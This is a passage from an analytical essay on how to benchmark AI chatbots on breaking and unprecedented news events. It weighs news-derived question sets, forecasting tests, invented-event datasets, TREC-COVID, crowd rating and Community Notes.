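Suzgun and colleagues showed that a benchmark can be updated quickly. They wrote 150 new questions a day and had the answers graded while the stories were still news, whereas NewsBench changes its prompts monthly. Their benchmark adapted, without a panel of experts, to events that no model could have learned about in training. If Forum AI means that no automated benchmark can do this, it is wrong, at least about checkable facts in recent events.

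The scores need careful interpretation because multiple choice makes the task easier. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the five options. Accuracy averaged 87% with the options and about 71% without. Grok 4's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 22, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. Three AI judges graded the open-ended answers and agreed unanimously on 95% of them, but no person checked their grades.

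A further experiment suggests that the answer options help chatbots guess correctly. With web search off, the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the US and Canada questions correctly, when random guessing would have scored 20%. With search on, they scored between 89% and 97%. Most news is a new development in a story the model already knows something about, so an informed guess can often be right.

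#### What the chatbots got wrong

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that even without GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so the researchers looked at which websites they cited. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet.

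Some of the gap may come from the test itself. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search engines towards English pages. BBC Hindi also runs more stories about local affairs, transport and education, which the chatbots found harder in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 errors by cause. The chatbot had failed to find useful material in 39% of cases, and in 33% it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. It had misread the correct source in only 3%. All three models agreed on little more than half the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but search was clearly the main problem.

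The 33% also depends on whether the answer key is right. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping sources put the figure at 10% to 12%. A chatbot that answered 10% was marked wrong. The two figures may cover different dates or define the workforce differently, and the test doesn't establish which is the better answer. The researchers call such answers "smart wrong", but some of them reflect disagreements between sources, and a shipping specialist might have agreed with the chatbot.

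The researchers found and corrected only four faulty labels in the answer key for the 2,100 questions. A subtler problem was that the question writer sometimes dropped a qualification. An article that said "more than 34%" became a question whose correct answer was 34%, and "less than C$5m" became C$5m. This matters little in trivia, but in breaking news the qualification may be the most important part of the sentence, and a chatbot that keeps it gets no credit if the key leaves it out.

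#### Questions with a mistake in them

In the false-premise experiment, Gemini 3 Flash changed one detail in questions about real events, and the researchers gave 100 of the altered questions to each of four chatbots. One question asked how much of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the federal government, the Heritage Foundation said the White House had started or completed. The BBC had reported 53% but credited the Center for Progressive Reform. The chatbots could also answer that they had insufficient information.

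The four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service and days, but between 19% and 70% on questions with false premises. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Users often misremember names and dates, so a benchmark whose questions never contain false premises will miss a serious weakness.

The lower scores are harder to interpret. Suzgun and colleagues describe success in one place as rejecting the premise or recovering the true facts, and in another as declining to answer. If only declining counted, a chatbot that explained who had really published the 53% figure and then chose 53% would have failed, even though its user would have been well informed. That could explain some of the gap between the 78% of false premises that Claude detected and the 46% of questions it got right. The experiment also covered only four days of English-language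 news. It shows that software can test for false premises quickly, but the scoring needs to distinguish answers that correct a false premise from answers that accept it.

#### Borrowing the answer key from reporters

The research team didn't need to know about shipping or Syrian detention camps, because the method takes its domain knowledge from BBC journalists, who had already established the facts. This works well for an election result. But in an unprecedented event, the reporters may be as unsure as everyone else, and any mistakes they make will end up in the answer key. The chatbots draw on much the same coverage, so they may repeat a mistake and be marked correct.

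Careful wording can avoid much of this. Suppose that in the first week of a new pandemic the health ministry announces that the disease does not spread between people, and the BBC reports the announcement. The question "What did the ministry say about transmission?" has a sound answer even if the ministry is wrong. If the question were instead "Does the disease spread between people?", an answer key taken from the article could be wrong and would penalise a chatbot that expressed doubt. Several of Suzgun and colleagues' questions ask what a source said, such as how many detainees an Iraqi spokesman said had arrived from Syria. A daily benchmark could use such questions from the first morning of a pandemic. It would measure whether chatbots accurately report what people are saying, which is useful, but not whether the chatbots are right to believe it.

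### Questions about the future

Forecasting tests avoid the problem of a mistaken reporter by scoring predictions against what later happens. The evaluator asks the AI how likely an event is before anyone knows the answer, then scores the probability once the outcome is known. The answer cannot be in the training data because it doesn't exist yet. It also comes from the event itself rather than a panel of experts, so it can show that experts were wrong.

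The usual measure is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator averages the scores over all the questions, and lower is better. Suppose a chatbot gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last until the end of the month. If it lasts, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it collapses, the score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

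The rule rewards forecasters for being honest about their uncertainty. If ceasefires of this kind last 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, which is the lowest and therefore best average possible. One who says 100% will average 0.30, and one who says 50% will average 0.25. Unlike the scoring that the Columbia Journalism Review criticised, this rule heavily penalises bluffing.

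#### How AI systems are doing

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the best-known test of this kind for AI. It has two kinds of questions. Software generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated sources, such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from sites where people bet on or predict events, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The benchmark compares AI with superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records.

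In an earlier update, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081. For comparison, a forecaster who is always 89% sure and right 89% of the time would score about 0.10, and one who is always 91% sure and right 91% of the time would score about 0.08. A later post, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the difference at 0.017 and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. The leaderboard now adjusts for question difficulty and, as Epoch AI explains, converts scores to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

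AI seems to have caught up slightly early. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. However, there may be too few results to detect a real difference between the systems and the superforecasters. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

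Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions each season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. Two benchmarks with different designs therefore both indicate that the best AI systems are now close to very good human forecasters on this kind of question.

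#### Copying the market

The agreement doesn't show how much of the skill is the AI's own. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each system the current market price, which already combines the views of many people. A system can get a good score by repeating that price. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, raises this problem in *Not So Fast*. It notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model was given, where 1 would be a perfect match.

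Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any forecaster beat the market price. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, including many versions of AI systems. Among those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price. None clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. So it is hard to tell from the market half of ForecastBench whether an AI understands an event or copies a good estimate. Hiding the price would help, but only if the systems couldn't find it with a web search. Dataset questions don't have this defect, but they mostly reward looking up a long series of numbers and extending it sensibly.

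Rankings can also change as more answers come in. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one remained above them in April. A system has to wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard, so its score there is little help to an editor who wants to know whether a chatbot is handling tonight's crisis well.

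#### Someone has to think of the question

Forecasting tests have a more basic problem with unprecedented events, which is that somebody must imagine an event before a test can include a question about it. Dataset questions come from templates that extend existing data series, so they will not cover a disease that nobody has identified. Market questions depend on what people find interesting enough to predict, and Good Judgment objects that many of these are familiar, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

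People do sometimes imagine an event before it happens. In summer 2026, forecasters were asking whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the top human and AI forecasters gave this a 5% chance, and that AI then did it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a longer run of forecasts that were too low, with superforecasters among the worst. Because the Millennium Problems question was written in advance, scoring the forecasts exposed the error. The error also suggests that success on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to events with little precedent.

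Once an unprecedented event has begun, question writers can quickly write questions about it. On the second day of an outbreak, they can ask how many countries will report cases within a month. But many of the questions that matter most in a crisis are conditional, such as how infections would differ if schools closed rather than stayed open. Only one of those futures will occur, so nobody can score the comparison directly. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander. The institute is now trying a strategy game called Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and watch what follows, which is possible only because the game's events are invented.

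### Questions about invented events

NeoQA applies the same idea to news. Glockner and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 15 timelines of ten events each, with fictional people, companies and places. In one, a blogger called Selvia Renek accuses a firm named Amber Glaze Delights of hiding where its ingredients come from. Because the events are invented, a model trained more recently won't know more about them unless the test itself leaks, which the researchers tried to prevent by encrypting the data.

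GPT-4o wrote each event as a list of 20 to 30 separate facts. For the next event, it proposed several incompatible developments, and the software picked one at random so that the story wouldn't follow a real scandal with only the names changed. The researchers also compared the names with Wikipedia. GPT-4o then wrote news articles in four styles (progressive, conservative, objective and sensational), each using some of the facts. Finally, it wrote multiple-choice questions, most of which required facts from two sentences.

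This gives the evaluator unusual control. The software tracks which article contains which fact, so it can remove an article and change the correct answer from "the blogger doubted whether the scheme was strong enough" to "unanswerable". It can also generate a question about what Renek questioned about the scheme's cost, when Renek never mentioned the cost. A model loses marks for answering when the evidence is missing, so a program can grade at least one form of the judgement that nobody knows the answer yet.

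The main score combines accuracy on answerable questions with accuracy on unanswerable ones:

score = 2 × answerable × unanswerable ÷ (answerable + unanswerable).

A model scores zero if it always admits ignorance or never does. The best model in the main experiment, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored 53.2 out of 100. Based on the published breakdown, it got about 74% of answerable questions right but only about 42% of unanswerable ones. The models often filled gaps in the evidence with plausible guesses. For example, when the article identifying a person was missing, most of their errors were answers given as if they had read it. These were fairly small models from 2024 and earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the method would work just as well on a newer system.

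Tests about invented events have their own problems. The researchers threw out 42.5% of the answerable questions they had generated because GPT-4o could not answer them correctly from the facts it was supposed to have used. Three human annotators then checked 350 of the remaining cases. Their majority verdict matched the key 94% of the time, though they agreed only moderately with one another. In another check, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 54% of a sample of two-fact questions without seeing any articles, when guessing would have given 25%. It could not have remembered the answers, because the events never happened. Glockner and colleagues suspect that a language model can more easily guess what a similar model would write.

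In principle, evaluators can invent events as strange as they like, so this method seems well suited to testing AI on unprecedented events. NeoQA makes little use of this freedom. Its stories are consistent with common sense, and an argument over a food company's suppliers is the sort of thing that happens every year. An evaluator could instead invent a disease that spreads in an unfamiliar way, though the surprise would still be limited by the evaluator's imagination.

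A bigger limitation is that NeoQA gives the model its evidence. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, most chatbot failures came from not finding the right source, and NeoQA omits that step by design. Its articles differ in tone and in what they leave out, but software checks that each one reports its facts correctly. On the first day of a real disaster, some articles are wrong. Forum AI says that working out whom to believe requires an expert, but a model could get full marks on NeoQA without that skill. A later version could include articles with mistakes and rumours, since whoever invents an event always knows the truth about it.

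### A benchmark built during a pandemic

In 2020, researchers tried to build a benchmark for an unprecedented event while it was happening. The benchmark, TREC-COVID, tested search engines that looked for scientific papers about the new coronavirus. It used the methods of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations that NIST organises. Search is only part of what a chatbot does, but it caused most of the errors in the BBC test.

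A normal TREC evaluation gives teams two to six months to submit results and then takes one to three months to judge them, which was far too slow for a pandemic. The collection of papers, CORD-19, first appeared on March 16, 2020. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers released 30 questions on April 15 and collected results from 56 teams by April 23. They published the first 8,691 judgements when the second round opened on May 4, seven weeks after CORD-19 appeared. By the end of the fifth round that summer, they had 50 questions and 69,318 judgements.

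The organisers found questions by looking at what people were asking the National Library of Medicine, following doctors on social media and inviting suggestions on Twitter. They added five new questions each round. In July they added one about dexamethasone, a steroid, just as the main trial of the drug as a COVID-19 treatment was published. Because they could keep adding to the test, the organisers didn't need to foresee the pandemic, or even the next month of it. They admit that people came up with new questions faster than five per round.

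Software did the final scoring, but people decided which papers were relevant. Roberts and colleagues thought this required more knowledge of biology and medicine than the general public has, so they recruited 17 professional indexers from the National Library of Medicine, ten medical students whose hospital training had stopped because of the pandemic, and 40 other people with medical or biomedical degrees. At the organisers' assumed rate of 50 papers an hour, the judgements would have taken about 1,400 hours. Most judges were not experts in coronaviruses, and hardly anyone was an expert in the new one in early 2020, but they had enough background to tell whether a paper addressed the question.

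To save time, the organisers had people judge only the papers near the top of the search engines' results. In the first round, they took the top seven from one submission per team. Unjudged papers counted as irrelevant, which could have been unfair to an unusual search engine that found good papers the others missed. A later analysis by two of the organisers found that many more judgements would hardly have changed the rankings. They couldn't check how reliable the judges were, since usually only one person assessed each paper.

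*TREC-COVID* (Voorhees, Alam and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1,041 of the 51,000 papers in the first round had changed in some way three weeks later, mostly in minor details. The organisers attached each judgement to a dated version of the collection and had people look again at the papers that had changed. They did not revisit judgements when the judges themselves had learned more, although some judges said they would now decide differently. Dating the judgements, as NewsBench dates its responses, makes the benchmark a record of what seemed relevant at the time.

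The test was useful during the emergency as well as afterwards. In the first round, the best fully automatic search engine used no machine learning and no biomedical knowledge. From the second round on, teams could train their systems on the published judgements, and by the fifth round all of the top 25 fully automatic or judgement-trained entries had done so. The best system that hadn't used the judgements ranked 33rd. An AI developer facing a new kind of event could benefit in the same way from a few thousand early judgements by people with relevant training.

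TREC-COVID is strong evidence that benchmarks can deal with unprecedented events. But its judges had an easier job than someone grading a chatbot's answer. They decided whether a paper answered a question about hydroxychloroquine, for example, but not whether the paper was right, so a badly flawed study could count as fully relevant. Judging whether an answer had weighed the good and bad studies fairly would have taken longer and probably produced more disagreement.

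The method also depended on medical students being free at short notice, which is unusual, and on outside funding to pay the largest group of judges. Roberts and colleagues say that future evaluations cannot count on recruiting people this way. They suggest looking into crowdsourcing among people with biomedical training, which would provide many judges with at least some of the knowledge that Forum AI says crowds lack.

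## The case for pooling the judgements of ordinary people

The people who judged papers for TREC-COVID had at least some background in medicine or biology. Defenders of crowdsourcing think that pooling enough opinions can often make even that background unnecessary. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which ordinary people judged news stories and social media posts. Grading a chatbot's answer is a somewhat different job, but the experiments are still relevant because Forum AI complains that lay raters don't know what is going on, and people who can't tell whether a news story is true will struggle to grade an answer that relies on it.

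### How a group can know more than its members

Suppose one person in five knows whether a claim in the news is true, and everyone else tosses a coin. A person picked at random is then right 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If an evaluator picks 15 people at random and takes the majority verdict, it will be right about 79% of the time, even though most of them are guessing.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. In his jury theorem, an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

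the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1) ÷ 2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above 50%, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If p is below 50%, a larger group does worse. Fifteen people who are each right 40% of the time, perhaps because a hoax is convincing, produce a correct majority only about 21% of the time.

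The theorem depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose all the raters rely on the same false early report in 30% of cases, and in the other 70% they judge independently and are each right 60% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often the majority would then be right.

| Number of raters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, except for a shared false report in 30% of cases |
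|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 42% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 55% |
| 51 | 93% | 7% | 65% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 70% |

No crowd, however large, can do better than 70% here, because every member is wrong whenever the false report is circulating.

Forum AI's remark that raters are "often as confused as everyone else" could describe raters who are guessing or raters who have all read the same mistaken story. A vote removes most of the errors if raters are guessing, because their errors point in different directions, but hiring more raters doesn't help if they have all been misled in the same way. The second case seems more likely in the first hours of an event, when dozens of outlets may be repeating one agency report. Experts may have read the same report, and would do better only if they knew to doubt it.

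### Lay panels and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,128 Americans with three professional fact-checkers. The researchers used 207 articles from a set supplied by Facebook, whose software had selected them because they concerned politics or health, looked misleading or were spreading widely. Each lay rater, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, read the headline and opening of 20 articles and answered seven questions about their accuracy. Half the raters also saw who had published each article. The fact-checkers researched each article online for up to half an hour.

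The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They could call an article true, misleading or false, or say that they couldn't tell, and they all chose the same verdict for only 49% of the articles. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of politically balanced groups of lay people who had seen the publisher's name. For groups of eight, the correlation with the fact-checkers' average rating was 0.58, not significantly lower than 0.62. For groups of 22, it was 0.66, significantly higher than 0.62.

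This comparison makes the crowd look better than it was, because an average of three people's ratings contains less noise than one person's and is easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the other three as closely as they agreed with one another, the fourth's ratings would correlate with their average at about 0.72. By that standard, the group of 22 did slightly worse than one professional.

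This is still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article and did no research. Ten raters cost roughly 90 cents per article. Individual raters often misjudged the headlines, so the accuracy came from pooling. Raters who knew more about politics agreed more with the fact-checkers, but a group of 26 knowledgeable people did not do significantly better than a mixed group of 26. Selecting knowledgeable raters mainly helped by roughly halving the number needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Forum AI may be right that knowledge makes individuals better judges, but it doesn't follow that a large group must consist of knowledgeable people.

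The crowd did worst on articles that divided the professional fact-checkers. A group of 26 people, given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that most did not, rated the first higher 86% of the time. This rose to at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and fell to between 74% and 78% for the rest. Some of that drop must come from errors in the gold labels, since a two-to-one verdict is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one.

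Other experiments have had similar results. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a review by a team that overlaps with Allen's, describes strong correlations between the judgements of crowds and fact-checkers across different experimental designs and groups of participants. But Allen and colleagues warn that both crowds and fact-checkers might perform differently when facts change quickly, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

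### Stories less than three days old

In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) ran the closest direct test of crowds on recent events. Each day they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of three groups of unreliable news sites, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one with no clear slant. About 90 Americans and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. In total, the researchers collected 12,883 lay evaluations of 135 articles.

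The researchers grouped the lay raters into many crowds of up to 25 people and compared each crowd's verdict with the most common verdict among the fact-checkers. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* reports that when the most popular answer won, crowds matched the fact-checkers' verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning models, which used the crowd's answers as inputs, reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for professionals on the same articles.

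That is the best experimental support for Forum AI's view of crowds, and it is fairly modest. Ordinary people were about ten points worse than a professional, and the professionals disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of the articles. Choosing politically knowledgeable raters barely helped under simple voting. But someone who can name the Speaker of the House may know nothing about vaccines, so the experiment doesn't establish how much subject knowledge would have helped.

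Godel and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results were less favourable than those of Allen and colleagues. Many of the articles in Allen's study, which Facebook had selected, were months or years old, so the truth was better established. They also included stories from mainstream outlets, which people seem to judge more accurately. Finally, Godel's raters had the full article, while Allen's saw only the headline and opening. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of novelty.

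The researchers also point out that crowds first became famous for guessing the weight of an ox at a country fair, where nobody was trying to deceive them. People who write false stories try to be believed. If they fool more than half of the raters, the 40% column of the table applies, and adding people makes the crowd's verdict worse.

### Looking it up

A conscientious rater who was unsure about a story would search for more information. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson et al., 2023) reports five experiments that tested whether this helps people judge popular news stories. The gold label was again the most common verdict of professional fact-checkers. Two of the experiments compared people who were told to search online with people who were not. In the other three, the same people judged a story before and after searching.

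| Experiment | Time since publication | Change in false stories rated true | Change in true stories rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | up to 48 hours | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people, before and after | up to 48 hours | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. Same people, before and after | 3 to 6 months | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. Same people, COVID-19 stories | up to 72 hours | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
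| 5. Separate groups, with searches recorded | up to 72 hours | +10.7 points | +15 points |

In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false stories. It generally made them more likely to believe true ones too, so part of the effect is that searching makes people more trusting. Belief in true stories rose more than belief in false ones in the experiments with separate groups, but less in the before-and-after experiments. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called a story false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

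In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. When people looked up a false story, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% for a true story. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which a search engine finds little except unreliable material. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned none. Belief in false stories rose among people who saw poor results but not among those who saw good ones. The researchers did not assign the results at random, so other differences between these people may have contributed.

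Data voids can give a crowd the shared error in Condorcet's problem, because raters who paste the same phrase into the same search engine will see much the same pages and may make the same mistake.

The third experiment repeated the second with new people several months later. Its figures imply that about 37% of people believed the false stories before searching, compared with about 32% in the first two days. Lay judgement did not improve with time, and searching still made it worse. Obscure false stories may therefore be hard to judge even when they are no longer new, because often no reliable outlet ever covers them.

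Searching online can improve raters' judgements. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after looking for information online, and the average rating of the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Evaluators who let raters search should probably check what the search engine returns for a given question, and perhaps supply sources themselves.

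### Agreement across political camps

X has tried to solve part of the shared-error problem with Community Notes, which it launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In the pilot, the note with the most "helpful" ratings appeared under the post. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors favoured notes from their own political side. X therefore switched to a bridging algorithm, which requires approval from people who usually disagree.

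The main formula, as Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets it out, is

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term combines the rater's viewpoint, f_u, with the note's, f_n. The software estimates all of these from past ratings. A note normally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear publicly.

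Suppose, for example, that ratings run from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5, and no rater is unusually generous. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. If the left rates a note 1 and the right rates it 0.2, the formula gives i_n = 0.1 and f_n = −0.4. X wouldn't publish the note, even if nine-tenths of the raters were on the left, which would make the note's plain average 0.92. If both sides rate a note 0.95, then i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0, and X would publish it.

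Requiring agreement between political sides removes mistakes that are common on only one side, but not those that both share, such as a wrong early death toll that nobody has a political reason to doubt. It also suppresses true notes that one side dislikes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that users never saw 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American election, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. The journalism institute Poynter (2025) reports that the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita recommended that platforms lower the required level of agreement.

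#### Accuracy

Research on the quality of notes is mostly encouraging. A study in the medical journal JAMA found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were accurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. About half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies. But contributors could draw on scientific literature, which they would not have in the first weeks of a new disease.

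They also rely on professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that notes cite fact-checking sources up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested, and concluded that successful community moderation depends heavily on professional fact-checking. The crowd's accuracy therefore depends partly on that of the experts it reads. Meta, which replaced its American fact-checkers with a similar system in 2025, has the same problem. In 2026 its Oversight Board, which the company funds, warned about the programme's "dependence on the broader information environment's reliability", in an opinion quoted by Full Fact, a fact-checking charity that works with Meta.

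Not all notes are fact checks, either. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the November 2026 midterms. About a quarter concerned American politics, and many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context.

#### Delay

Most notes never appear, and those that do usually arrive late. Laprevotte studied 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or about 11%. Estimates of the average delay between a post and its note range from 15 to 26 hours. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience after 15 hours. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that, for health posts, the median wait for someone to write a note was 10.4 hours, and raters took another 7.2 hours to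 reach a verdict.

Some of the delay is deliberate. To stop a handful of early ratings from deciding the outcome, X's software shrinks a note's helpfulness score when it has few ratings. Laprevotte shows that the score is approximately

i_n = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97),

where k is the number of ratings and r is the score the note would approach if similar ratings kept arriving. A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an r of 0.5 needs 36. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the system, about a third of the notes that had met the other main conditions had a high enough r and lacked only volume.

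Getting enough ratings for each note is becoming harder. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that users submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Total ratings therefore hardly grew (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). AI accounts now write some of the notes, which adds to the number that need rating.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. On past data, this would have added 35,945 notes. Users to whom X had shown notes at random rated the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. Notes that both systems published would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner. But five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%. About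 a third of the notes that the rule published early would also have failed it once more ratings came in.

The current system performs poorly on at least one kind of recent event. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news sites, said that X had failed to flag 93.1% of the posts NewsGuard had identified as making false claims about the midterms. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported that only 13 of the posts carried notes, which implies a sample of about 188. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the percentage may not apply to election falsehoods in general.

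A missing note is hard to interpret, because raters may have disagreed about it or may never have seen it. In October 2025 an AI account proposed a note that falsely dated a video of that month's No Kings protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread anyway, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). This doesn't show that raters caught the error, since well over three-quarters of the notes written around that time had not received a verdict. A missing note also doesn't mean that the post is accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that X doesn't let notes that vouch for a post earn the "helpful" status they would need to appear beneath it.

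An AI evaluator could avoid much of this trouble by paying people to rate particular items right away, as Allen and colleagues did. Ten people who each need 36 seconds can finish within a minute if they work at the same time. But paying them wouldn't make the two political camps agree or give either camp information that hasn't been published yet.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a few raters have seen a correction that the rest have missed, and in an ordinary vote the rest will outvote them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person what the answer is and what share of other people will give each answer. The evaluator then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

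Suppose an early report blames a factory explosion on a bomb, but investigators later find a gas leak. An evaluator asks 100 people whether it was a bomb and what percentage of people will say yes. The 65 who have seen only the early report say yes and expect 90% to agree. The other 35 have read about the gas leak and say no, but they expect 75% to say yes because they know the bomb story has spread widely. The average prediction is that about 85% will say yes (0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 75). Only 65% do, so the correct answer, "no", is the surprisingly popular one.

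The method works because people who know the truth often also know the popular mistake, while people who make the mistake rarely know there is a correction. MIT News reports that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote across tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. If a majority vote got 30 of 100 questions wrong, the method would get about 24 wrong.

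None of those tests involved breaking news, where the method has two weaknesses. If no rater has seen a correction, the method has no hidden knowledge to find, and the 70% ceiling remains. The method could also promote a rumour. Suppose 80 of 100 raters correctly accept the official account and, never having heard the rumour, expect 97% of others to accept it too. The other 20 believe the rumour and expect 75% of others to accept the official account. The average prediction for the official account is about 93%, but only 80% choose it, so the method selects the rumour. Believers in a fringe theory usually know that most people reject it, which makes them look like the informed minority the method is designed to detect. An evaluator would need to test the method on real rumours before using it to grade news.

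### How an answer looks to its readers

Ordinary people are the right judges of AI answers when the evaluator wants to know what they think. In 2025, for example, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall asked Americans whether chatbots seemed politically slanted. They collected answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, removed the models' names, and had 10,007 people compare the answers in pairs, producing 180,126 assessments.

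Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), adds that one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people perceived less slant.

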